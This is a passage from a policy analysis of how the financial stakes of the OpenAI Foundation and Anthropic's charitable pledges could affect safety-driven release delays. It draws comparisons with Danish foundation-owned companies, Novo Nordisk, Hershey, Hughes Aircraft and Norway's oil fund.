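The attorneys general could prevent this by saying that the Foundation's financial interest doesn't count in a safety decision, even when the money would go to charity. The Foundation could also adopt that rule itself.

### How new investors shrink the stake

A simple formula gives the dilution from each funding round. If a company is worth V before it raises M in new money, it is worth V + M afterwards, and the existing shareholders own V / (V + M) of it. So for any one of them:

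new stake = old stake × V / (V + M)

Reuters put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in March 2026, after it raised $122 billion, so it was worth $730 billion before the round. The round would have diluted the Foundation's 26% stake to 22.3% (26% × 730 / 852), which matches Not For Private Gain's estimate. The $11 billion that OpenAI raised in November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, would have diluted it further, to about 22.1%.

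The actual stake is probably a little smaller than the formula gives. Commentators in 2026 put the Foundation's wealth at about $180 billion. If that was the value of its shares after the March round, they made up about 21% of the company. The formula leaves out shares that OpenAI issues to employees or uses to buy other companies, which could explain the difference.

The Foundation's stake can shrink as a percentage without losing value. At March's prices, 26% of a company valued at $730 billion and 22.3% of one valued at $852 billion are both worth about $190 billion. A funding round costs the Foundation money only if the company sells new shares for less than they are worth. By November, 22% of OpenAI would have been worth about $275 billion. A 10% fall in that value would cost the Foundation about $27 billion, nearly twice the loss calculated from the tax filing.

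A safety delay that lowers the share price also increases the dilution of the Foundation's stake when OpenAI raises money, but the effect is small. If OpenAI raised $100 billion at a value of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's stake would fall from 22.1% to 20.5%. If a delay had first reduced the company's value by 10%, the stake would fall to 20.3%.

### What an ordinary endowment does differently

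A university endowment usually spreads its money over many companies and other assets. If it puts 1% in each of 100 companies and one loses half its value, the endowment loses 0.5%, while a charity with all its wealth in that company loses 50%.

Mint's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Comeback Triggers $2 Billion Windfall* reports that the foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, owns about 59 million shares in the chip company Nvidia. When Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive, its shares rose by more than 30% in a day and the foundation gained roughly $2.3 billion. A decision by OpenAI's board could raise or lower the OpenAI Foundation's wealth as much, and the Foundation's own directors might make that decision.

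The EyesOnOpenAI coalition wants the Foundation to diversify in case AI shares collapse. The Foundation also wants to help society cope with harm from AI, and a serious accident could destroy much of OpenAI's value just when that help was most needed. But if AI succeeded so well that many people lost their jobs, owning AI shares would give the Foundation more money to help them. It should probably keep some AI shares, but in several companies.

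American charities also have a legal duty to invest prudently. Delaware and California have adopted a model law that requires a charity to diversify its investment funds unless special circumstances make not diversifying better for the funds' purposes. The law does not apply to assets that a charity holds mainly to carry out its work. The Foundation's Class N stock, which gives it control of the board, clearly fits that exception. Its ordinary shares fit less well, because Taylor described them as a way to fund philanthropy. The Foundation could argue that they protect its control, since it can vote them against an attempt to remove directors. That argument might justify holding a large block, but hardly the whole stake.

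Endowments also must decide how much to spend now and how much to keep. The economist James Tobin argued in 1974 that trustees should treat generations fairly, so that today's students do not benefit at the expense of future ones. Yale University, where Tobin taught, pursues this aim with a smoothed spending rule. In simplified form, Yale spends 80% of the previous year's amount, adjusted for inflation, plus 20% of what it would spend by taking a target percentage of the endowment, which has been 5.25%.

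Suppose the OpenAI Foundation followed this rule, had spent $7 billion last year and held $140.2 billion. With inflation at 3%, its grants next year would be as follows.

| | Fund keeps its value | Fund falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of last year's grants, plus inflation | $5.77 billion | $5.77 billion |
| 20% of the target amount | $1.47 billion | $1.32 billion |
| Next year's grants | $7.24 billion | $7.09 billion |

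A 10% fall in the fund reduces grants by only 2% in the first year. If the fund stayed at the lower value, grants would gradually fall further, but grantees would have time to adjust. A rule like this would make an expensive delay easier for the Foundation to accept, because no grantee would face a sudden cut.

Tobin's idea of fairness fits the Foundation less well than it does a university. Yale expects its students in a century to need roughly what its students need now, but OpenAI expects AI to change the world much sooner. If the next ten years decide whether AI is safe, a dollar spent on safety research now could do far more for later generations than a dollar saved for them. The Foundation therefore has a reason to spend more than 5% a year, and so to sell shares sooner.

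### Payout and business-holding rules

American tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. A private foundation usually gets its money from a family or company, and must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. If it pays out too little and doesn't make up the shortfall in time, it owes a tax of 30% of the missing amount, and more if it still doesn't pay that amount out.

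The Musk Foundation, for example, has $16 billion in assets, five percent of which would be $800 million. It gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, according to JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026), an Indonesian-language report. That does not prove it broke the rule, because a foundation can make up a shortfall the following year.

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it has no duty to pay out 5% of its assets each year. On $140.2 billion, that would be about $7 billion. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring, even though it received only $4,433 in contributions in 2024. Many charities keep this status by showing that enough of their support over five years came from the public. Dividends count as support from investments, but gains from selling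 shares do not count. A charity that relies on this test can therefore sell valuable shares without endangering its status, but large dividends could put that status at risk.

If the Foundation became a private foundation, another rule, which limits how much of a company it can own, would cause more trouble. Together, a private foundation and its insiders can usually own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if someone unconnected with them controls the company. Congress introduced these limits in 1969 because it worried that rich families were using foundations to keep control of their businesses. A foundation that receives too much stock as a gift normally has five years to get rid of the excess.

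If the Foundation were reclassified as a private foundation, the 20% limit would probably force it to give up control of the company. Tax rules normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and the Foundation's Class N stock elects all of them. Cutting its stake in the ordinary shares from 22% to 20% would not help. Critics who want the Foundation to pay out 5% should ask for a separate payout promise, because reclassification could end the control they want it to use.

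### Hold, sell or separate

The Foundation could keep all its shares, sell them gradually while keeping the Class N stock, or give them to another charity. The table shows how a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would affect the Foundation under each policy, based on its holding at the end of 2025.

| Policy | Foundation's loss | Who controls the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the shares | $14 billion | Foundation | Its wealth depends on one company |
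| Sell half and invest elsewhere | $7 billion | Foundation | Less gain if OpenAI grows |
| Give the shares to a separate charity | None | Foundation | The other charity bears the loss |

Taylor sees an advantage in keeping the shares, because the charity has more to give away as the company succeeds. So far the results support him. If the Foundation had sold half its shares when the restructuring closed, it would have received about $65 billion. The shares have roughly doubled in value since then, so it would have missed a gain of about the same amount, less whatever it earned on other investments. But nobody could have been sure of that gain in October 2025, and a director responsible for medical grants should not assume it will happen again.

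Selling gradually would reduce the Foundation's interest in a high share price, but it would also leave it fewer votes to protect its directors from removal. If it sold a tenth of its remaining shares each year, it would have 59% of its current holding after five years and 35% after ten. At November's valuation, the first sale would be worth about $27 billion. That would be hard to arrange privately but easier after a listing, since Anthropic sold nearly three times as much stock in a single sale.

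If the Foundation's directors knew that a model was about to fail its safety tests, selling shares just before the news came out could break securities law. A fixed schedule, run by an outside manager who hears nothing about unreleased models, would reduce that risk. The directors might also want to postpone bad news until after a sale. Many small sales would reduce that pressure, because the share price on any one date would matter less.

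California has a precedent for putting the wealth in a separate charity. When nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, their charitable wealth went to new foundations, such as the California Endowment, whose boards were independent of the companies. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that those deals established the principle that charitable assets need independent governance. OpenAI could go further than the insurers by creating a separate charity while its existing Foundation kept control of the company.

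The controlling Foundation would need only a little of the money. A $500 million fund, less than 0.4% of what the Foundation's shares were worth at the end of 2025, would provide $20 million a year at a 4% payout, enough for the team of 20 experts described earlier. The Foundation's directors could then judge a delay without considering its effect on their grants, and would no longer need to ask the company for oversight staff.

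But a separate charity could become a powerful opponent of delays made for safety. A foundation that funded its fight against cancer with $275 billion of OpenAI stock would attract sympathy when it criticized any delay that lowered the share price. It should therefore sell most of the stock over several years and have no vote on removing OpenAI's directors during that time.

Separating the wealth and then selling the shares is probably the best policy for safety. The Foundation's directors are unlikely to choose it unless officials press them, because it would take away most of the Foundation's money. It also wouldn't solve the larger problem, which is that nine of the 11 directors sit on the company's board. Directors who think mainly about the company would think that way whether the Foundation had $140 billion or $500 million.

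### The charities waiting for Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's arrangement resembles the one with a separate charity, because the trustees who elect directors own no stake in the company. But the founders, who hold a majority of the votes on most other matters, have promised 80% of their shares to charity. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued the promised shares at $112 billion at the listing price.

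If Anthropic's shares fell 10% from that price, the founders' holdings would lose about $14 billion. If the founders keep their pledge, charities would bear $11.2 billion of this loss and the founders $2.8 billion. The pledge therefore removes most of their personal reason to avoid a costly delay, but it gives them a charitable one. The charitable reason may be harder to resist, because a founder who would be ashamed to release a model early for his own profit might feel differently about doing it to pay for malaria nets.

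This works only if the founders give the money away. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". A pledge is usually a weaker commitment than a completed gift, so the founders could strengthen theirs by transferring shares now to charities they do not control.

Anthropic plans to commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if shareholders approve. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund could make large donations or directly pay groups of people, such as workers harmed by AI. For every 50% that Anthropic's value rises above a baseline, the board can add another 2% of the shares. At the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% is worth $75 billion. If the value then rose by half to $2.25 trillion and the board added the first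 2%, the fund's 7% would be worth $157.5 billion. Like the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, the fund would grow in value faster than the company.

The fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. But the fund would then have no independent board to insist on its share of the money, and the 5% payout rule would not apply to it. Its spending would depend on both Anthropic and Anthropic's share price.

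Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund and the other commitments would together dedicate roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes. Most of this comes from the fund's 5% and the roughly 8% of the company that the founders have promised. Gifts by employees, which Anthropic matches with its own non-voting stock, may make up much of the rest. The total is close to the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. Anthropic has not given the shares to its trustees, but about as much charitable money depends on its share price as on OpenAI's.

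Some charities are already planning around that money. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expected much more funding for this kind of work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged to supply more of the mobile phones that recipients need. These preparations are sensible, but a long delay at Anthropic would hurt organizations more if they had already hired staff or made promises.

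The same dependence could affect people who are supposed to criticize AI companies. Coefficient Giving also funds AI safety work, and its founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally, but a safety researcher whose grants ultimately come from Anthropic stock may still hesitate to call for a pause that would reduce its value. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, said groups like his have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. It would be just as important for organizations that monitor AI companies to find funders whose money is not in AI shares.

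## What foundation-owned companies show

Denmark has more than a century of experience with foundations whose wealth consists mainly of shares in one company they control. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since 1882. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies and 70% of the value of its stock market. Bosch in Germany and the Tata group in India have similar owners. These companies offer decades of evidence on whether a controlling body with no owners is patient and whether it stays independent enough of the managers to oversee them well.

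### Control that nobody can buy

A Danish founder typically sets up the foundation near the end of their life and irrevocably gives it a controlling block of shares. The foundation's board usually elects its own successors, so nobody can buy the foundation or vote its directors out. A few founders had an outside body appoint the board instead. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences, for example, appoints the Carlsberg Foundation's whole board.

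Outside investors can still own most of the company. Suppose Larch, the imaginary company from earlier, has 100 shares. A foundation owns 25 that carry ten votes each, and investors own 75 that carry one vote each. The foundation casts 250 of the 325 votes, or 77%, while investors receive 75% of any dividend. The drug company Novo Nordisk has a similar split: the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) says it holds more than 25% of the shares and more than 70% of the votes.

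Most of these foundations put the company first. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which Hansmann and Thomsen consider typical, makes continuing and developing the founder's business the foundation's first purpose. The foundation gives money to good causes only "in so far as this purpose is fulfilled". Danish law does not require such foundations to give anything to charity.

The directors have little to gain or lose personally. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, they earned about $13,000 a year on average, a third of what directors of listed companies earned, and one in ten were unpaid. Their average age was 64, so few were trying to impress a future employer. A government regulator checks that they follow the charter but stays out of business decisions, and private citizens generally cannot sue them for running the company badly.

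Studies of Danish companies have found that foundation-owned ones are about as profitable as others and have steadier earnings, even though economists would normally expect them to perform poorly because nobody with money at stake can discipline the people in charge.

Hansmann and Thomsen give some reasons to be careful with this comparison. Foreign buyers often take over the most successful investor-owned companies, which then leave the Danish stock exchange and drop out of the comparison group. Foundation-owned companies may also be short of capital and invest only in their best projects. This would raise their average return, but they might earn more in total if they also took on the merely good projects. Smaller foundation-owned companies also tend to do worse than their competitors, while larger ones tend to do better.

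### How patient the companies are

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. It left out financial firms and adjusted for differences in size, industry and profitability. It also compared the foundation-owned companies separately with family-owned ones, which also have a reputation for long-term thinking.

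| Measure | Compared with all other companies | Compared with family companies |
|---|---|---|
| Part of assets paid for with owners' money instead of debt | 11 percentage points higher | 6 points higher |
| Variation in the largest owner's stake | 3.5 points lower | 2.6 points lower |
| Managers leaving each year, per company | 0.07 fewer | 0.03 fewer, on weaker evidence |
| Chance of closing down or merging into another company | Lower | No clear difference |
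| Index of long-term behavior, from 0 to 1 | 0.012 higher | 0.010 higher |

The difference in debt matters most for safety. A company that owes little can lose several months of sales without worrying about its lenders, so its directors are freer to be careful. Anthropic has $895.4 billion of spending commitments, which leaves it much less room to lose sales.

The results for managers are more mixed. Foundation-owned companies generally kept their managers longer, but the difference disappeared after a year of losses. Foundations may be more patient than other owners only while a company is making money.

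The index combines nine accounting measures of how a company invests, employs people and finances itself. The foundation-owned companies scored higher mainly on finance. Among larger companies, the foundation-owned ones scored lower on investment, so an owner that avoids debt does not necessarily invest more for the long term.

Thomsen and colleagues estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies lasted beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of the others, but much of this gap could come from the way foundations acquire companies. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies with identical prospects are still in business after 30 years, and 20 of the surviving founders then give their companies to foundations. Every foundation-owned company will have lasted at least 30 years, compared with 180 of the other 980, or 18%. Foundation ownership would seem to have helped the companies survive, even though the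 foundations did not own them during those 30 years.

A fairer comparison starts at age 30. Of the companies that had lasted that long, about 30% of the foundation-owned ones were gone by age 60, compared with 80% of the others. The difference is still large, but the founders had chosen which companies to put into foundations. A founder whose business is stable and has little debt is more likely to want it to last forever than one whose business is struggling, and may also find it easier to do without outside investors. Thomsen and colleagues think such selection is very likely and do not claim to have shown that foundation ownership made the companies patient.

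The foundations have also helped to pay for this research. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) added that the project had received grants from nine of them, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The Carlsberg Foundation gave Thomsen another 1.05 million kroner in 2020 (Carlsberg Foundation, *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*, 2020). The studies' figures come from company accounts and official registers, which would be hard to slant, but researchers also choose which questions to ask. Nobody in this literature seems to have asked whether foundation-owned companies harm outsiders less.

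In a German study, *Foundation owned firms*, Draheim and Franke (2017) found that foundation-owned companies employ more people for their size than similar companies do. They had expected other groups to gain influence where no owner is pressing for money. Employees are better placed to use that influence than people who might be hurt by the company's products, because employees are inside the company every day. At an AI company where staff own shares, more influence for employees could mean more pressure to release a model.

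### Distance between the foundation and the managers

Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundation-owned companies with each other, which avoids some of these problems. They studied 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, in each of which a foundation held more than half of the votes. At one extreme, the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, and the foundation had no office of its own. At the other, the foundation had different directors and a separate address, and outside investors owned part of the company.

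They scored each foundation from 0 to 5 on this kind of distance and on whether it had a general charitable purpose. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, a substantial difference given that the average return was 5%.

Board overlap was one part of the score. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4% on their assets, while those that shared more earned 3.8%. Companies did best when some of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board, which usually meant one or two people. Companies with no shared directors did worse, perhaps because their foundations knew too little about the business, but they made up only 7% of the sample.

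Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance from the company makes foundation directors think like owners. Someone who helped approve a plan on the company's board will find it awkward to criticize that plan later on the foundation's board. Companies with higher scores for distance also replaced their chief executives more often, especially when profits were poor.

Higher profits could instead lead to higher scores, since a profitable company can more easily attract outside investors and pay for a separate office. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated 1998 scores for 84 of the foundations. Those scores predicted profits in 2003–2008, but profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. They also argue that many founders chose their boards almost by accident, from friends and family, so well-run companies had not simply picked the best structure.

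This is decent evidence that distance helps, though one year's profits are a noisy measure. The link between score and profit also disappeared when the analysis looked only at changes within each company over time, perhaps because the scores hardly changed. Overlap is one part of the score and gave only a weak result on its own, so the evidence doesn't show that a company could nearly double its profits by taking one shared director off its foundation's board.

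Foundation control did not prevent dangerous risk-taking at some Danish banks. A 1988 law allowed savings associations to become listed companies controlled by foundations, and initially required a majority of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board as well. Of the 17 associations that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor oversight. Denmark dropped the board requirement in 2011.

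Many banks without foundations also failed in that crisis, so overlap was at most part of the cause. But the foundations had no owners demanding quick profits, and they still did not stop their banks from taking reckless risks. Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that the lack of an admired founder also contributed. Directors of the industrial foundations often see themselves as a founder's heirs, whereas the banks' foundations were created by law.

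Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so OpenAI would score no points for separation on Hansmann and Thomsen's scale. Their results suggest that it should have only one or two shared directors, enough to keep the Foundation informed. Anthropic's trustees are separate from the company's board, which gives them distance but may leave them with too little information.

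Hansmann and Thomsen measured profit, however. A foundation with more distance from its company may be better at making managers pursue whatever the foundation wants, which in Denmark was usually a successful business. They also expected foundations with a general charitable purpose to press harder for profits, since profits pay for grants, but the evidence for this was weak. If it is true, making the OpenAI Foundation's board more independent while leaving it with $25 billion of grants to pay for could make it a more demanding investor as well as a better overseer.

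### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Wegovy's success made Novo Nordisk Europe's most valuable company in 2024, but then its American rival Eli Lilly began to take its customers. By May 2025 its shares had fallen 53% in a year, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation told the board that it was dissatisfied (Fortune, 2025). The board replaced the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, who had expected a routine video call with the chair, Helge Lund.

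The Foundation had pushed for this. According to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*, the Foundation asked for more representation on the board and for talks about changing the chief executive sooner. Its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had once run Novo Nordisk, joined the company's board as an observer.

In the autumn the company's board offered to add some directors with new skills and keep most of the existing ones, but the Foundation still wanted a larger change. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides had failed to agree and that Lund and six other directors would leave. Only the head of the Foundation's investment company and four directors elected by employees would stay.

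The Foundation's complaints were commercial. It said the board had been too slow to recognize changes in the American market and too cautious about replacing management, and it wanted more attention to selling directly to consumers, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. Sørensen linked the board's slowness to weak growth in Wegovy sales and to large layoffs, according to BioPharma Dive. In their announcements, neither side accused the other of neglecting patients or the Foundation's charitable aims. The Foundation could argue that selling more Wegovy improves people's health, which is part of its stated vision. If so, the same sales served both its mission and its income, and the dispute did not test which came first.

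At a meeting on 14 November, shareholders elected the Foundation's candidates with more than 90% of the vote. The Foundation's own votes were enough to win, so the result is weak evidence of what other investors thought. Sørensen became chair of the company while remaining chair of the Foundation, which no one had done before at Novo Nordisk. Virginia Business reported concern that he was gaining too much power. He replied that he wanted to make himself "redundant as quickly as possible" and would stay for two or three years at most, after which the Foundation would return to a more distant role.

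Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned 1.6% of the company, abstained on his election. It abstained again on his re-election in March 2026, citing concerns about shareholder protection, according to Chopping's (2026) German-language report, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*.

Novo Nordisk is good evidence that a foundation can use its power. The Foundation wanted to protect the company's growth, forced the decision itself, and got a new board 24 days after the dispute became public. The distance that Hansmann and Thomsen recommend probably helped, because most of the Foundation's directors did not have to vote to remove themselves from the company's board.

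The case gives much less reason to expect patience from a foundation owner. The Foundation has existed since 1924 and has no investors to satisfy, yet it removed most of the company's board after about 18 months of bad results. A long-term owner may reasonably act fast if it thinks a rival is about to win the market permanently. AI developers often give the same reason for moving quickly.

### Hershey's trustees try to sell

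The American chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife, Catherine, founded a school for orphans in 1909, and he later put most of his fortune into a trust for it. By 2002 the trust held about 31% of the Hershey company's shares and 77% of the votes, similar to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's holding in Novo Nordisk. The shares made up more than half of the trust's assets, so a decade of poor chocolate sales could have hurt the school.

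The trustees decided to spread the risk by selling the company. When the news broke in July 2002, the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. But the town of Hershey, Pennsylvania, depended on the company for jobs, and workers, residents and former pupils protested that a buyer might close the local factories.

Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, asked a court to stop the sale. He was running for governor at the time, and his own office had reportedly encouraged the trust to diversify before the plan became public. In early September the court temporarily blocked the sale. Later that month the trustees voted 10–7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley, and abandoned the plan to sell. Most of the trust's directors left before the end of the year. Pennsylvania then passed a law that requires such trustees to notify the attorney general before giving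 up control of a company, and allows the attorney general to ask a court to step in.

The trust existed to support the school, and the trustees were trying to protect the school's money. Fisher used his power over charities largely to protect the town, whose residents the trust had no special duty to serve. The school kept its income and the chocolate company stayed independent, but the trust remained heavily invested in its stock.

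In a 2008 study of the share price around these events, two law professors, Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick, estimated that the trust lost roughly $850 million from the failed sale. Hansmann and Thomsen object that the company did better than its industry and the wider stock market over the four years around the dispute. This is a fair answer to the claim that foundation control ruins companies, but it does not show that blocking the sale was good for the school. The trustees could have sold to Wrigley and invested the proceeds in other shares, and in 2002 they had no way to know how well chocolate would do.

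The trustees could also have sold some of their shares and kept control, because they had far more votes than they needed. They would have raised less money, since a buyer pays extra for the right to run a company. The OpenAI Foundation has the same option, and selling ordinary shares while keeping control should alarm state officials much less than the Hershey plan did.

The Hershey case also shows that an attorney general may end up defending local interests. Fisher acted quickly and effectively when a sale threatened jobs in his state just before an election. An attorney general may have less incentive to act against a dangerous AI model, because the people it might harm live all over the world and most of them cannot vote in California or Delaware.

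### The sale of Hughes Aircraft

In December 1953, Howard Hughes, the aviator and film producer, created a charity called the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and gave it all the stock of his company Hughes Aircraft, which made radar and missiles for the American military. He made himself the institute's only trustee, so he kept control of both. By then, the company's leading engineers had quit over the way he ran it, and the Air Force, its main customer, was demanding changes.

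The institute was officially for medical research, but for years it spent very little on research compared with the value of Hughes Aircraft, which it owned. Critics in Congress called it a tax shelter, and the tax authorities disputed its status for decades. Hughes Aircraft did well in the meantime. In 1960 it built the first working laser, and in 1963 the first communications satellite to keep pace with the Earth's rotation. The institute demanded little in dividends, so the company faced little pressure for quick returns, even though the institute was doing little for its stated purpose.

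Hughes died in 1976 without a valid will or a successor as trustee. Delaware's attorney general went to court over who should run the institute, and in 1984 the court appointed a new board of trustees. The new trustees soon decided to sell the company, and General Motors bought it in 1985 for about $5.2 billion in cash and stock.

Under Hughes, the institute had mainly protected his control. It got trustees who cared about medicine only after he died and a public official sued. With the money from the sale, it became one of the world's largest private funders of biomedical research. The company fared less well. General Motors combined it with its own electronics business and later sold it in pieces, including the missile business to Raytheon in 1997.

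The institute could sell without betraying its mission because medical research does not depend on who makes radar. The OpenAI Foundation's mission, however, includes how the company builds and releases AI. If the Foundation sold its control, it could pay for excellent research, as the institute did, but it would have no more say over the company's AI than any other charity. The institute's history therefore supports selling ordinary shares to pay for grants, but not giving up the right to appoint directors.

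It also shows how long a charity can neglect its purpose when nobody independent sits on its board. Hughes remained the sole trustee for more than 22 years, although the institute's failings were well known.

### What carries over to AI developers

Danish foundations and the founders of AI developers have both found ways to take investors' money without giving investors control. The Danish evidence suggests that this arrangement can last for generations without making a company inefficient. It also supports giving the foundation a board mostly separate from the company's and keeping the company's debts low.

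Foundation-owned companies provide weaker evidence on safety, because their foundations mostly want them to survive and stay independent. In the earlier example, a delay cost an AI company $5 billion and prevented $20 billion of expected harm, of which the company would have borne $1 billion. A patient owner might count more of the lawsuits and lost trust that would come years later. Even if that doubled the company's share of the harm to $2 billion, an owner that cared only about the company would still release the model without the delay.

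An owner that wants its company to last has a strong reason to avoid disasters that could destroy it. If its company collapsed, a Danish-style foundation would lose its main purpose and most of its wealth, and it could not sell beforehand without giving up the control it exists to keep. So foundation ownership could make an AI company more careful about a catastrophe that would ruin the company, even if the foundation did not care about the victims.

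But in a race, falling behind also threatens a company's survival. The Novo Nordisk Foundation saw Eli Lilly as the danger and wanted a board that would move faster. A foundation that controlled an AI developer might fear a rival's next model more than a rare accident, because only the model is certain to come. To accept a delay for safety, its directors would need a purpose that puts outsiders' safety above the company's position, as OpenAI's rule on safety decisions does.

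Danish directors can also usually agree on what their founder wanted, because a charter records it and the founder had finished building the company. OpenAI's founders are alive, and two of them have fought in court over what they originally agreed, so its directors cannot settle a hard question about safety by asking what the founders intended.

The greatest practical difference between these companies and AI companies is how much money they need. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits only companies with enough capital and income to pay for much of their own growth. The average company in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample had assets of a little over $500 million. OpenAI raised more than 200 times that in a single funding round in March 2026.

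The Danish voting system would not preserve a foundation's majority through fundraising on that scale. In the Larch example, the foundation has 250 of 325 votes. If Larch sold 175 new shares with one vote each, the foundation would have exactly half of the 500 votes and lose its majority. A company that kept raising money would soon reach that point. OpenAI's Class N stock and the Anthropic trust's special share avoid this problem, so the AI developers have the stronger design in this respect.

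But a foundation with voting control cannot make investors put in more money. Carlsberg can pay for a new brewery out of its profits, so its foundation can ignore shareholders who dislike its plans. An AI developer that needs another $100 billion next year has to offer terms that investors will accept, whoever appoints its directors. In 2024 investors used OpenAI's need for money to make it promise a new structure. The Danish comparison will become more useful if AI companies ever earn enough profit to pay for their own computers. Their directors could then approve a long delay without first asking whether anyone would fund the next model.

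## What large public funds and university endowments show

The Danish foundations mostly wanted a healthy business, so they seldom had to keep a rule that cost money without helping the company. Norway's oil fund had to keep such rules for two decades, selling shares in some companies on ethical grounds and publishing what this cost. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the practice, amid concern that the rules could force the fund to sell some of its largest holdings.

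### Who decides what in Norway

The Government Pension Fund Global invests the Norwegian state's oil and gas income abroad. It was worth about $2.3 trillion in October 2026, and four bodies share the work of running it.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Parliament | Approves the choices that matter most for risk, return and ethics |
| Finance ministry | Sets the strategy and the index that the fund follows |
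| Norges Bank, the central bank | Invests the money through its unit Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) |
| Council on Ethics | Investigates companies and, until November 2025, recommended which ones to exclude |

The Norwegian government's 2026 white paper on the fund stresses that the bank chooses investments independently of the ministry. But the bank has limited room to depart from the ministry's index, which covers thousands of companies and puts 70% of the money in shares. About 97% of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on that index.

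Under a spending guideline, the government may withdraw about 3% of the fund a year over time, which is the return it expects after inflation. At the end of 2025, 3% of the fund was about 638 billion kroner. The guideline leaves money for later generations, but the state still relies on the fund for about 27% of its 2026 budget. If the fund permanently lost a tenth of its value, the government would eventually have to cut about 2.7% of its spending or find other money to pay for it.

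By law, the fund seeks the highest possible return at an acceptable risk, and NBIM must manage it responsibly within that aim. In 2021, however, Parliament unanimously affirmed that the fund has two "equally important ethical objectives", according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). The first was to earn returns for present and future generations, and the second was to stay out of companies that contribute to serious ethical violations. The second objective cost very little at the time, which made it easy for politicians to call the two equal.

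### How the fund excluded a company

The Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* describes a slow procedure with several chances for a company to defend itself:

1. The Council, whose members the ministry appoints, searched the fund's holdings for possible violations.
2. It asked the company for information. If the case concerned the company's conduct, the company could also comment on a draft recommendation.
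3. The Council recommended that Norges Bank exclude the company or place it under observation, usually for four years.
4. The bank's board made the decision. It could also tell NBIM to keep the shares and press the company to change.
5. NBIM sold the shares, and the Council then published its recommendation with the full reasoning.

Under its rules, the fund was supposed to exclude every producer of tobacco, recreational cannabis or certain weapons, including nuclear ones. The bank could also exclude companies for conduct such as human rights abuses or severe environmental damage, but it didn't have to.

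The Council assessed more than 1,000 cases between 2015 and 2025, and Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on its advice. The bank did not follow every recommendation. It put seven companies that the Council had wanted to exclude under observation instead. In 2024 it also negotiated with Bolloré, a French group, over violence and harassment of workers, and excluded it a year later when the talks failed.

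MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* reported that other investors relied on the published reasons, which drew on months or years of investigation. Publishing the reasons also made it harder for the Council and the bank to treat similar companies differently, because anyone could compare the cases.

### What the exclusions cost

NBIM calculates the effect of ethical exclusions by comparing the fund's share index with the same index without them. Its figures cover 2006 to 2025.

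| Reason for exclusion | Effect on total return | Effect per year |
|---|---|---|
| Products | −3.51 percentage points | −0.04 points |
| Conduct | +1.10 points | +0.01 points |
| All exclusions | −2.42 points | −0.03 points |

At the fund's present size, 0.03% of the value of its shares is roughly $480 million a year, about half of what it costs to run the fund.

Excluding companies for their conduct earned the fund money, because those companies did worse than the market on average. Most of the cost came from excluding weapons manufacturers. By 2016 all the exclusions together had cost 1.1 points, according to the pensions magazine IPE, so more than half of the total loss came in the next nine years.

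The ministry also removes excluded companies from the index it uses to judge NBIM, so the managers' performance doesn't look worse if, for example, an excluded tobacco company's shares double. When NBIM sells its shares in a company on its own initiative, as it did with 58 companies in 2025 because of concerns such as corruption or human rights abuses, the sale counts as an investment decision and can cause its returns to fall behind the index.

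### The rule reaches the largest companies

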